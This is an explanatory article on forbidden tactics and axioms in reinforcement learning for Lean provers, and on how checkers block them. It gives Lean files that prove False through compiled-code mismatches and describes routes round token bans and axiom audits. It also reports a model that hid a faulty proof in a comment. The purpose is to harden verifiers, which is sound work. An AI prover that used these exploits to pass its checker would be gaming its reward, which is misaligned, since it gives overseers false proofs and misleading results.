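# Forbidden tactics and axioms in reinforcement learning for Lean theorem proving

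## How Lean checks a proof, and what sorry, axioms and native_decide do

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write mathematical proofs in it as code, and Lean checks every step automatically, so its checks can also be used to train AI models. A model writes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. AI models that write formal proofs are called provers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and several others that learn from Lean's checks.

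However, Lean will also process a file in which a proof is missing (marked by the placeholder `sorry`), the theorem is assumed (as an added axiom), or the decisive step is the output of an unverified compiled program (through `native_decide`). All three have legitimate uses, but most checkers and benchmarks for provers ban them. To judge these bans, one has to know what each of the three does inside Lean, which a one-line theorem can begin to show.

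### From source text to verdict

The statement below comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

```lean
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

It concerns two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and a hypothesis `h` that `a = b`. The goal is to prove `b = a`. The word `by` opens a block of tactics, which are commands that each build part of a proof. The single tactic here closes the goal by supplying `h` with its two sides swapped.

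Lean handles this text in stages, which the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands shorthand, runs the tactics and translates everything into Lean's core type theory, a far simpler language than the one people write in. In that language a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For the theorem above, the elaborator produces this proof term:

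```lean
fun (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) => Eq.symm h
```

Lean passes the term to its kernel, the small program that makes the final check. The kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the declared statement. `Eq.symm h` has type `b = a`, which matches the statement, so Lean records the theorem.

Because of this design, nobody has to trust the tactics. A tactic may be huge, buggy or reliant on an AI model, but it only produces a term, and the kernel rejects a bad term whatever its source. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, makes this point when explaining Lean's trusted code base, which is all the software that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid. For an ordinary proof, this means the kernel, plus the operating system and hardware it runs on. A stricter definition also includes the parser and elaborator, unless someone exports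 the proof and checks it again outside Lean. One must also trust that Lean's logic is sound. Independent kernels exist in Rust and in Lean itself, so checking a proof with another kernel can reveal a mistake in the first. Release notes in the Lean Language Reference record fixes to soundness bugs in the official kernel.

### An error-free build and a complete proof

When the kernel accepts a theorem, Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a command-line build that finishes with no errors or warnings gives the same assurance. But this assurance covers only the current theorem and assumes that whatever the theorem relies on is correct.

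```lean
theorem helper (a b : Nat) : a = b := by sorry

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := helper 2 5

#print axioms two_eq_five
-- 'two_eq_five' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

`sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. People often use it to sketch an argument and fill in the parts later. Lean warns that `helper` uses `sorry`, but it doesn't raise an error and continues checking. The second theorem is false, but Lean accepts it without a warning because its own text contains no `sorry`.

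The last line of code exposes the problem. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the elaborator turns every `sorry` into an appeal to an axiom with the name `sorryAx`:

```lean
sorryAx {α : Sort u} (synthetic := true) : α
```

This declaration provides an object of any type, and since propositions are types, it proves any proposition. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results, so it finds `sorryAx` even when the gap is in a result the theorem uses only indirectly. Checking a finished proof this way is called an axiom audit. A search for the word "sorry" would also have caught the example, but only because `helper` is in the same file. If `helper` were in an imported file, the search would miss it.

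Users can declare axioms of their own, too. This example is from Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's manual, with the theorem renamed:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False

theorem two_eq_five_again : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

Anything follows from a proof of `False`, and the audit of this theorem returns `[false_is_true]`. The manual recommends caution because Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. A mathematician may still want one, for instance to explore what follows from an unproved conjecture.

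Lean supplies three axioms that ordinary mathematics relies on, called "the standard axioms". Strict checkers allow only these three.

```lean
-- propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b
theorem simple_equality (P : Prop) : (P ∨ False) = P := or_false P

-- Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
theorem same_class {α : Type} {r : α → α → Prop} {a b : α}
    (h : r a b) : Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b := Quot.sound h

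-- Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
noncomputable def pick {α : Type} (h : Nonempty α) : α :=
  Classical.choice h
```

`propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient, as when 3 and 10 become the same number modulo 7. `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member, without any method for finding it, which is why the definition above is marked `noncomputable`. Lean's proof of the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, also uses `Classical.choice`. The manual describes all three axioms as known to be consistent.

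If an audit lists nothing beyond `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the proof is complete and rests on the usual foundations. `sorryAx` means the proof has a gap, a name containing `_native` means it relies on compiled code, and any other name is an assumption someone added. The audit itself can have bugs, and the Lean Language Reference notes the fix for one that could make it omit one of the axioms behind `native_decide`. An audit also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. The reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and for that class it recommends a stricter tool, comparator, which also checks the statement against a trusted copy.

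### decide, decide +kernel and native_decide

Some propositions can be settled by calculation. For example, a program can check whether 7 is prime by trying the possible divisors. Lean calls a proposition decidable when it has a procedure that returns a yes or no answer together with a proof that the answer is right. Three variants of one tactic run this procedure. The examples need Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics formalised in Lean.

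```lean
import Mathlib

theorem prime_a : Nat.Prime 7 := by decide
theorem prime_b : Nat.Prime 7 := by decide +kernel
theorem prime_c : Nat.Prime 7 := by native_decide
```

The proof term behind `prime_a` is `of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)`. Kyle Miller explained how it works in *What's under the hood of of_decide_eq_true?*, a thread that Cheung (2024) opened in Lean's public chat. `Eq.refl true` proves that `true` equals `true`, but `of_decide_eq_true` needs a proof that the procedure's answer for "7 is prime" equals `true`. The type checker must run the procedure to confirm that these are the same claim, unfolding its definition step by step within Lean's logic. Under plain `decide` this happens twice, first in the elaborator and then in the kernel.

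`decide +kernel` skips the first run and sends the proof term straight to the kernel. The term is the same as for plain `decide`, as Miller wrote in *About native_decide*, a later thread started by Moreira-Rosa (2025). `decide +kernel` is nearly always faster when the proof succeeds. When the proof fails, plain `decide` may stop sooner because it unfolds fewer definitions. Neither variant adds an axiom of its own, and an external checker can verify both.

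With `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it, and uses an axiom to accept the answer without having the kernel check the calculation.

| Tactic | What evaluates the procedure | What one must trust | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator, then the kernel | The kernel | Slow; suits small calculations |
| `decide +kernel` | The kernel | The kernel | Usually faster than `decide` when it succeeds |
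| `native_decide` | Compiled code | The kernel, Lean's compiler, the C compiler and every hand-written replacement for a Lean function | Often faster by orders of magnitude |

Lean lets a programmer attach a faster implementation to a function with the `implemented_by` or `extern` attributes. The kernel uses the original definition, while the compiled program runs the replacement. Lean does not verify that the two agree, and where they disagree, `native_decide` can prove something false.

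Henrik Böving, who works on the compiler, said in the thread *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) that Lean has `native_decide` for performance, because it runs the same code several orders of magnitude faster than `decide`. Memory can matter as much as time. *A Lean-Certified Proof of $K_8(4, 2) = 23$* (2026) proves a result about covering codes, which are sets of words chosen so that every possible word of the same length differs from at least one of them in only a few places. It lets readers check its most computationally demanding steps either in the kernel or natively, and the kernel check of its main file needed 143.40 GiB of RAM.

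Sometimes the kernel cannot complete a computation at all. The compiler receives a recursive function as the programmer wrote it, but the kernel receives a translation into more primitive operations, and some translations unfold very slowly or get stuck. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of a trading card game, uses `native_decide` in 145 of its 2,627 theorems. Replacing it with `decide` failed or timed out because the kernel could not efficiently unfold one of the library functions used in the matrix calculations. A rewrite might have solved this, but it would have taken a lot of work.

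With enough work, a theorem proved with `native_decide` can sometimes be proved without it. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that any standard bilinear method needs at least 23 multiplications to multiply two 3×3 matrices with entries 0 and 1 in arithmetic modulo 2. The argument ends in a search that rules out 75,327,600 candidate cases. Tomar gave two formal proofs. One runs the largest checks through `native_decide`. In the other, the kernel evaluates every check, and the proof's audit shows only the standard axioms.

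### The 2026 redesign of native_decide

Older versions of Lean gave `native_decide` its power through a few general axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, in its older edition, gives the main one:

```lean
Lean.ofReduceBool (a b : Bool) : Lean.reduceBool a = b → a = b
```

This axiom is mathematically trivial, since `reduceBool` returns its input unchanged, but the kernel treated the function specially. When the kernel reached `Lean.reduceBool a`, it stopped unfolding definitions, ran the compiled code for `a` and used whatever result it returned. A second axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, asserted only `True` and served as a tag, so that an audit would show that the proof depended on the compiler. The same axioms covered every native calculation in a proof, so the audit did not show how many there were.

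Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different arrangement in February 2026, and it arrived with version 4.29.0 on 27 March. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) sums it up as one axiom per computation. The tactic now runs the compiled code itself, before the kernel sees anything. If the result is `true`, the tactic declares a new axiom stating exactly that result, and the kernel treats it like any other axiom. The manual's example is a sum:

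```lean
theorem bigSum : (List.range 1001).sum = 500500 := by native_decide

#check bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1
```

The second line shows what the proof has assumed, so a sceptic can examine each assumption separately and perhaps confirm it by other means. The proof still requires as much trust as before. Lean 4.35.0 then removed the old mechanism altogether.

The tactic `bv_decide` works the same way. It proves statements about fixed-length strings of bits, which come up in the verification of hardware and software, by handing the problem to an outside program known as a SAT solver. The solver returns a certificate, and a function inside Lean checks it. As *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) explains, that function comes with a proof that it approves a certificate only if the solver's conclusion is right. Nobody needs to trust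 the solver, then. But Lean runs the checking function as compiled code, so `bv_decide` also leaves an axiom behind. Breitner's announcement shows the audit of one such theorem before and after the change:

```text
before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
         Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
after:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
         bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
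```

A checker that permits only the three standard axioms rejects both versions. A checker that looks for the name `Lean.ofReduceBool` rejects the first but accepts the second, so anyone with a list of forbidden names had to update it.

### The training loop

A prover in training receives a formal statement and writes several candidate proofs. Lean checks each, the verdicts become rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) samples 32 candidates per theorem. The reward is often as simple as it could be. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) pays 1 for a proof that Lean verifies and 0 for anything else, and *PhysProver* (2026), which trains a model on theorems from physics, writes the same rule as a formula, for a statement $x$ and the $i$-th candidate proof $y_i$:

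$$r(x, y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(x, y_i) = \text{True} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward then depends on what `Verify` accepts. If it only checked for errors, the one-word proof `sorry` would earn full marks on every problem, and training would quickly teach a model to use it. *PhysProver* therefore gives 0 to any proof whose text contains `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, or `apply?`, which searches the library for a usable result. A rule that rejects any proof containing a listed word is called a token ban.

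Time limits also affect the reward. *Leanabell-Prover* treats a timeout as a failure, which it penalizes instead of scoring 0 as others do. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) allows Lean 15 seconds. Under rules like these, a correct proof by `decide` that takes the kernel 20 seconds to check earns no more than a wrong one, while `native_decide` might finish the same calculation almost instantly.

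Several of these systems update the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each proof against the others for the same statement. In its usual form, the score of proof $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update makes proofs with positive scores more likely and proofs with negative scores less likely. Suppose Lean accepts 2 of 32 candidates. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so each accepted proof scores roughly +3.9 and each rejected one −0.26. The two successes get a strong push. Now suppose both of them used `native_decide`, and the rules forbid it. All 32 rewards are 0, no proof stands above the average, and the model learns nothing from that statement in that round.

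## Constructed proofs of false statements through compiled computation

Lean users have published several short files that use compiled computation to prove `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. In Lean, `False` is a type with no members, so a function that takes a member of `False` never has to return anything. Lean can therefore safely provide `False.elim`, which turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any proposition. The previous section used it to prove 2 = 5 from a bad axiom, and it could prove Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation in the same way.

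This is why the size of a mismatch doesn't matter. In most software, a function that goes wrong on one input in a billion has a minor bug. But suppose that for a single input $x$ the kernel can prove that $f(x)$ is false, while the compiled version of $f$ returns true. Then for any statement $P$:

$$f(x) = \text{false} \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{false} = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \texttt{False} \;\Rightarrow\; P$$

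A prover that learned to write these few steps could collect its reward on every statement in the training set, including the false ones.

### One function, two versions

`native_decide` trusts compiled code, and the `implemented_by` attribute can make that code differ from the definition in the logic. The example below proves `False` from such a difference, using two definitions from Carneiro (2023) in *soundness bug*, a thread in Lean's public chat.

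```lean
def six : Nat := 6
@[implemented_by six] def zero : Nat := 0

theorem native_claim : zero = 6 := by native_decide
theorem kernel_claim : zero = 0 := rfl

theorem false_proved : False :=
  absurd (kernel_claim.symm.trans native_claim) (by decide)

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := false_proved.elim
```

The attribute makes the compiler replace calls to `zero` with calls to `six`, but in the logic `zero` is still 0. To prove `native_claim`, the tactic compiles a test of whether `zero` equals 6 and runs it. The program calls `six`, compares 6 with 6 and returns `true`, so the tactic adds an axiom stating that the test succeeded. The proof of `kernel_claim` runs no compiled code, because the kernel unfolds `zero` to 0 and finds the same number on both sides. `false_proved` combines the two claims into `0 = 6`, which `decide` refutes, and `anything` then proves any proposition.

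The kernel correctly checks the proof, but the proof relies on a false axiom, which an audit of `anything` would list.

Carneiro wrote the two definitions to show that the mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code, which allows proofs of false statements, can also cause invalid memory access. Lean can skip the bounds check on an array if the code includes a proof that the index is in range. In the logic, `zero` is a valid index into a three-element array, but the compiled program reads position 6, beyond the end of the array.

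### Mismatches that an author plants

The example works because its author declared a false replacement. Carneiro accepted the blame for a similar file because every `implemented_by` is in effect an axiom once a proof relies on compiled code. A reader who sees the attribute in the source at least knows which replacement to check.

`extern` and `csimp` create the same gap. `extern` replaces a Lean function with one written in another language, such as C. Eric Wieser pointed out in *idea* (Meiburg, 2025) that it can reproduce the effect of `implemented_by` when combined with a companion attribute. `csimp` replaces one function with another only when the programmer supplies a theorem that the two are equal. But the compiler doesn't track which axioms that theorem used, so a compiled program can depend on a bad axiom without any record of it in the compiled result.

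Lean can't simply drop these features. Meiburg proposed an option that would make `native_decide` refuse code with hand-written replacements, and Wieser replied that it would then be impossible to add natural numbers. Lean's logic defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number. This definition is impractical for computation, so compiled programs use a faster representation.

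A planted mismatch can also be hard to find afterwards. In May 2025, Carneiro posted a file in *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) with a false replacement that was active in only one part of the file. The file also redefined `bv_decide`, the tactic for strings of bits, to return the resulting contradiction. The audit listed only the axiom that a genuine `bv_decide` proof might list. The definitions looked harmless when printed, and a search for the attribute found nothing. Henrik Böving had argued that `bv_decide` runs only code from Lean's core library, whose replacements people can review. Carneiro's file shows that this defence depends on knowing that the real `bv_decide` produced the proof.

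The 2026 redesign helps with this because each axiom's name now includes the name of the tactic that produced it. However, according to Lean's documentation, the caller of the function that creates these axioms supplies the tactic's name. A custom tactic could presumably pass in `bv_decide`, so the name is useful for tracking honest work but is weak evidence of an axiom's origin when someone wants to deceive.

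Current versions of Lean still allow false `implemented_by` replacements. The Lean Language Reference warns that native evaluation depends on every definition with the attribute.

### Mismatches already present in Lean and its libraries

Some of the published files contain no planted flaw, and these are more worrying. One group exploits programs that read outside information that can change, such as a random number or the contents of a file. In Lean's logic a function always returns the same result for the same input, so Lean models these programs as functions that take the state of the world as an extra input. Until October 2025 the type of that input, `IO.RealWorld`, had exactly one value, so in the logic two identical readings had to agree, although on a real machine they can differ.

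*Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) collects examples of such proofs. One, contributed by Robin Arnez, reads a counter of the work Lean has done so far. Two readings are equal in Lean's logic but differ in the compiled program, which gives a contradiction. Rute then wrote the argument as a single tactic proof with no new axioms, attributes or outside definitions, so it would work even in a training setup where the model may write only the text after `by`.

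In late July 2025, Rute tried the proof on the newest build, where it failed, and thought the developers had fixed the problem. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at simplifying the code and that another version of the proof still worked. Rute then got the shorter proof working again by adding an unused parameter. The failure of an exploit is therefore poor evidence that the underlying mismatch is gone.

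The intended repair, in Lean 4.24.0, was to make `IO.RealWorld` opaque, so that proofs can't see how Lean defines it (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.24.0*, 2025). The published files all write down a state of the world by hand, which is no longer possible. Carneiro had warned in the thread *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025) that this would not be a complete solution. A program can reuse an old state, which rewinds the world in the logic but not on the real machine. Nobody in the thread turns this weakness into a working proof of `False`.

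Mathlib also had a mismatch between compiled code and logic in 2025. Lean sorts types into levels, and Mathlib's `Shrink` gives an equivalent copy of a type at a lower level when one exists. A contributor had used `implemented_by` to let programs convert between a type and its copy, assuming that an element looks the same in memory before and after. In September, Aaron Liu derived `False` from this in *Cardinality model incompatible with Lean compiler*, a thread begun by Hernández (2025).

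Liu's proof compares the natural numbers with a variant in which 0 and 1 count as the same number. The members of the two types match up one to one, and Liu could prove that the types' copies under `Shrink` are equal, so elements can move from one type to the other. In the logic, 0 and 1 from the variant are a single element and must arrive as the same natural number, but the compiled program moves them unchanged, so they arrive as 0 and 1.

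Hernández had found a similar contradiction in February, but only by adding an axiom that types of the same size are equal. Liu needed no extra axiom or attribute. Until then, one participant, Weiyi Wang, had understood that `native_decide` was fairly reliable if a proof used only core Lean and Mathlib. Two days later, Kim Morrison posted a change that reverted the faulty conversion.

Core Lean has had such disagreements too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0* (2025) lists a fix to `String.prev`, which steps back one character in a string. Its compiled behaviour had differed from its definition. The notes don't mention a proof of `False`, though such a disagreement could in principle supply one. Rute expected faulty replacements to be the most likely problem in practice and said that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it.

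Lean continues to add new replacements as it grows. For example, numbers of type `Float` used to have no content in the logic, so the compiled version had nothing to contradict. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a new logical model of them, while compiled programs still use native arithmetic. The developers checked the model against that arithmetic on a standard collection of test cases, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

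The compiler itself can also be wrong. Arnez suggested defining a compiler bug as anything that lets `native_decide` prove `False` under otherwise sound conditions. By this standard, the dangerous bugs are those that silently return a wrong answer, while a crash is harmless because it produces no proof. For example, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0-rc1* (2026) notes that until version 4.29.0, dividing the smallest machine-sized integer by −1 crashed the program on common processors.

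Compiled code can also produce strange results that aren't contradictions. Lean lets programmers run functions marked `partial` without proving that they terminate. Olšák (2025) used one to build what amounts to an endless natural number. In compiled code, it evaluates as larger than any ordinary number it is compared with. Accepting these results means accepting "nonstandard" natural numbers, which logicians have long studied and which Olšák considers odd but consistent.

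### The proof that listed no axioms

All the 2025 examples show up in the audit, so a ban on them can be enforced. But in October 2023 Carneiro posted a proof of `False` for which `#print axioms` reported no axioms.

Under the old design, the kernel ran compiled code whenever it encountered `Lean.reduceBool`, but an audit showed only the axiom that `native_decide` used alongside it. Carneiro called the function directly, without the tactic or the axiom. His file defines a program that reads a random byte and returns whether it is at least 128. Two theorems each have the kernel run the program, one to prove that the result is false and the other to prove that it is true. Each theorem succeeds half the time, so both succeed on one run in four, and Carneiro advised readers to run the file a few times.

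Lean's developers responded by adding the `Lean.trustCompiler` axiom to mark any use of `Lean.reduceBool`. Its first version stated `False`. Within hours Carneiro reported that "the robots" had found it "very effective", and the developers changed it to the harmless `True`. They released the fix in version 4.2.0-rc2.

Until version 4.23.0, the audit could still omit the new axiom, because it did not list axioms that a proof reached only through other axioms. A checker that looked only for `Lean.trustCompiler` would have missed such a proof. Version 4.35.0 completely closed the route Carneiro used by removing the old mechanism.

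Carneiro's file doesn't contain the word `native_decide`, so a ban on that word would not have caught it. An axiom audit would also have missed it. The tool lean4checker, which runs stored proofs through the kernel a second time, did reject the file. This was partly luck, because the tool has no access to compiled code and so also rejects correct proofs that rely on native evaluation.

### Honest and adversarial use

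People built these files to break the system. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if it aims for a valid proof, even if the code contains mistakes, and malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a bug. `native_decide` offers little protection against a malicious author, who needs only one mismatch and can usually create it.

The files are much weaker evidence of a problem in honest work. A compiled check that 7 is prime goes wrong only if the code it runs has a fault, so the error in `Shrink` does not affect it. In the thread by GasStationManager, Kevin Buzzard compared honest use of `native_decide` to calculating in Python, which people trust without formal verification. In the thread by Moreira-Rosa, Böving distinguished cases by who controls the code. If the user wrote everything that `native_decide` executes and an attacker can choose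 only the input, the result can be perfectly sound. The manual similarly describes `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy because the code it relies on is fixed and vetted.

Avoiding native evaluation still leaves some risk. Version 4.33.0 fixed several soundness bugs in the kernel, some of which could have made even comparator, the strict checking tool, accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an independent kernel. But Carneiro judged in 2023 that inconsistencies in compiled code were considerably more common than true soundness bugs, and an independent kernel can't recheck a native calculation.

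None of this measures how often `native_decide` gives a wrong answer in ordinary use. GasStationManager, who works on checking AI-written proofs, thought that most uses of it in such proofs were benign. But the reward can lead a prover in training to exploit a mismatch without any intent to deceive. Cameron Zwarich, who was working on the `IO.RealWorld` repair, wanted to prioritize bugs that people running reinforcement learning on Mathlib were likely to hit over those that only a deliberate attacker would find.

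## What libraries, checkers and benchmarks forbid

Anyone who accepts Lean proofs from strangers or AI models needs a rule for rejecting proofs that rely on a gap, an invented axiom or compiled code. Library maintainers apply their rule before publishing a proof, benchmark authors before scoring it, and people who train provers before rewarding it. Nearly all of them ban `sorry`, but they disagree about `native_decide`. Some enforce their bans by searching the proof's text for forbidden words, while others use Lean to list the axioms the finished proof depends on.

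### Mathlib's policy

Mathlib does not accept proofs by `native_decide`. Its documentation page *Linter against deprecated syntax* explains that the tactic relies on the whole compiler being correct, and the compiler is so large and complicated that someone could probably use it to prove `False`. Tomar, whose native proof about 3×3 matrix multiplication falls under this ban, got Lean to accept a proof of `False` another way, using a toy checker compiled from an out-of-date definition. This worked because Lean looks up a compiled checker by name and doesn't test whether the compiled version matches the current definition.

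In May 2025 Mathlib's automated tests did not yet look for the tactic. Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed a linter, which is a program that warns about unwanted code. Eric Wieser asked whether the real request was for an axiom check, and Kyle Miller at first thought that an axiom check alone would do. Miller then partly came round to the linter, because it reacts quickly and can tell a contributor why Mathlib doesn't allow the tactic. But the tactic has other spellings, such as `decide +native` and `decide (config := { native := true })`, and Miller wasn't sure how to catch them all reliably. The documentation of the finished linter still warns that it may miss the longer spelling. It also describes the linter as a way to discourage certain syntax "without being a ban". (The linter flags `admit` as well, but only because `sorry` is the more common name for the same thing.)

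A daily job also checks all of Mathlib with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, against a list of permitted axioms. Hanson (2026) noticed in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?* that the list contained the three standard axioms plus `Lean.trustCompiler`, which marked reliance on compiled code in older versions of Lean. Chris Bailey explained that two definitions in Lean's core files mentioned `Lean.trustCompiler`, so the list had to include it even though no proof in Mathlib used native evaluation.

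How strict a list of permitted axioms is depends on which kernel checks the proof. Robin Arnez also showed that, in Lean's own kernel at the time, the main axiom behind `native_decide` followed from `Lean.trustCompiler`, so permitting `Lean.trustCompiler` there also permitted native evaluation. Permitting it in nanoda was harmless, because nanoda cannot call the compiler and treats `Lean.trustCompiler` only as an axiom asserting that `True` is true.

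### Token bans and axiom audits

In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) used both methods of enforcement to test AI models on 297 unsolved conjectures from a collection that Google DeepMind had formalised in Lean. Hatfield presented the benchmark in February 2026, a few months after building it. Each proof had to build in Lean without warnings and contain none of 19 banned tokens, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`. The benchmark then ran `#print axioms` on the result.

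Two proofs of the same trivial theorem show how a token ban and an axiom audit can disagree.

```lean
theorem harmless : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  first | decide | native_decide

theorem missed : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  decide +native
```

The command `first` tries its alternatives in order and stops at the first success. In `harmless`, `decide` succeeds, so `native_decide` never runs. An audit finds no axioms, but a ban on the word `native_decide` still rejects the proof. In `missed`, the word does not appear, but the proof runs compiled code, and an audit lists an axiom with `_native` in its name.

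A list of forbidden tokens can include `+native`, but it must also cover the longer spelling of that option, as well as `bv_decide` and any custom tactic that calls the compiler under another name. Checking only the submission also misses axioms declared elsewhere. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that if a benchmark's problem file declares an axiom `h : P`, any solver can "prove" `P` by citing `h`, with nothing suspicious in the solver's text. The paper recommends forbidding axioms in problem files and in everything those files import.

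Token bans also depend on how the search treats comments and names. A plain text search for `sorry` rejects a correct proof with the comment "no sorry needed", and a search for `admit` rejects a lemma named `admits_solution`. Liu, Lin and colleagues removed comments before checking the proofs in their benchmark, discussed below, but they did so because a model had put a faulty proof inside a comment, where Lean ignored it.

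Some researchers list forbidden words in the prompt. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computational and applied mathematics, uses a prompt that instructs the model to avoid `sorry`, `axiom`, `admit`, `unsafe` and `opaque`, along with `apply?`, `exact?` and other commands that search for a proof. The list does not include `native_decide`. Such an instruction may prevent some failed attempts, but whether the model is penalized for using a forbidden word depends on the checker.

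An axiom audit avoids most of these problems because it checks the finished proof. The safest kind lists the axioms it permits. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026), a computational result in number theory, uses an automatic check with three conditions: no `_native` constants, no `sorryAx`, and no axiom beyond the standard three. The last condition makes the other two nearly redundant, and it needed no update after the redesign that Breitner announced.

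*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a project that proves properties of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, reports that a bug in the audit command `#print axioms` can make it leave out axioms that a proof reaches through imported inductive types (types defined by listing the ways to build their members). The project instead uses its own script, which follows the dependencies of every declaration in the library, including definitions, and fails if it finds any axiom beyond the three it allows.

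A text search can still catch some things that an audit misses. SafeVerify, a checker described below, works on compiled Lean files, where attributes such as `implemented_by` and `extern` are difficult to detect, so its documentation suggests searching for those words in the source. These attributes hardly matter for a theorem that never runs compiled code, since the kernel ignores the replacement code they specify. They matter more when the task is to write a program and prove it correct, because users will run the compiled version.

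An audit also cannot establish that the file proves the intended theorem. In a May 2025 discussion where Jason Rute called for an official checker, one example file redefines `+` on natural numbers to mean multiplication and then proves `1 + 0 = 0`. The file builds, its axioms are acceptable, and printing the theorem still shows `1 + 0 = 0`.

Hatfield's benchmark had a related gap, which Adomas Baliuka and others pointed out. Hatfield agreed that the first version did not deserve the label "zero-trust" and planned to add comparator, which also checks statements. At that point, the benchmark's only success was a proof that Google's Gemini 3 Flash found in 178 seconds. Hatfield believed it solved an open problem of the mathematician Ben Green. Paul Lezeau replied that the formal statement was a trivial bound already in the literature and that someone had wrongly tagged it as open, an error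 that no ban on tactics or axioms could have caught.

### Checkers that replay the proof

Lean lets users write programs that manipulate Lean itself, and such a program can also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel to be checked. Users call this environment hacking. The tool lean4checker guards against it by sending each stored declaration through the kernel again. According to Lean's *Deprecated* notice, the tool has come with Lean itself since version 4.28.0, under the name `leanchecker`.

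Neither the notice nor the tool's original documentation lists permitted axioms. The tool used to reject `native_decide` proofs anyway, but since the redesign the kernel treats a native result as an ordinary axiom, so a replay alone should now accept these proofs. Anyone who relied on the tool to exclude compiled code now also needs an axiom audit.

GasStationManager's SafeVerify adds the missing checks. It takes two compiled files, a target with the statements and a submission with the proofs, and replays both. Each theorem in the target must appear in the submission with the same name and type, and completed definitions must have the same content. The submission may depend only on the three standard axioms, although the user can edit that list. `native_decide` therefore fails. According to the documentation, it also fails because it produces no proof term for the kernel to check.

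SafeVerify has known gaps. By default, it replays the submission but not the libraries that the submission imports. If a finished definition in the target calls an unfinished one, SafeVerify lets the solver rewrite both, because both depend on `sorry`. It reads files that Lean has already built, so it offers no protection against code that runs during the build and tampers with the computer. Its documentation suggests building in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can change.

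Strict checking can be slow when a training run produces many proofs. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service for Lean with a faster check, `verify_proof`. It rejects `sorry` and any axiom outside the standard three, but it skips the replay and so assumes that the kernel checked every declaration in the normal way. The paper describes this risk as acceptable because environment hacking is rare in typical AI-generated proofs. That may be true of today's proofs, but rewarding a model for passing the check could make such hacking more common.

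AXLE users can also loosen the rule with a setting described on the *verify proof* page. The setting is for helper lemmas that the user has not proved yet, and the page also suggests it for `native_decide`. On Lean 4.28.0 and earlier, the user adds the old native axioms to the setting by name. When the user names a lemma, the service stops reporting `sorry`, other errors and forbidden axioms inside it.

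### Comparator, step by step

The Lean Language Reference calls comparator the "gold standard" for checking proofs. The organisation that develops Lean built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The judge writes one file and the prover writes another, as in this small example:

```lean
-- Challenge.lean, from the judge
theorem sum_check : (List.range 101).sum = 5050 := sorry

-- Solution.lean, from the prover
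theorem sum_check : (List.range 101).sum = 5050 := by
  decide +kernel
```

Lean's *Comparator* documentation sets out what happens next.

1. **Trusted challenge file.** The judge writes the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Everything the file imports must be trustworthy too. A separate settings file names the theorems to check and the axioms to permit.
2. **Sandboxed build.** Building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so comparator builds both files in a sandbox where they can write to little beyond the project's build folder. The judge must not compile the solution beforehand, since it could then alter the challenge.
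3. **Export.** A second program, also in the sandbox, converts each compiled file into a plain description of its declarations. Comparator avoids loading the compiled files themselves because Lean copies them almost directly into memory, where a maliciously crafted file could do damage.
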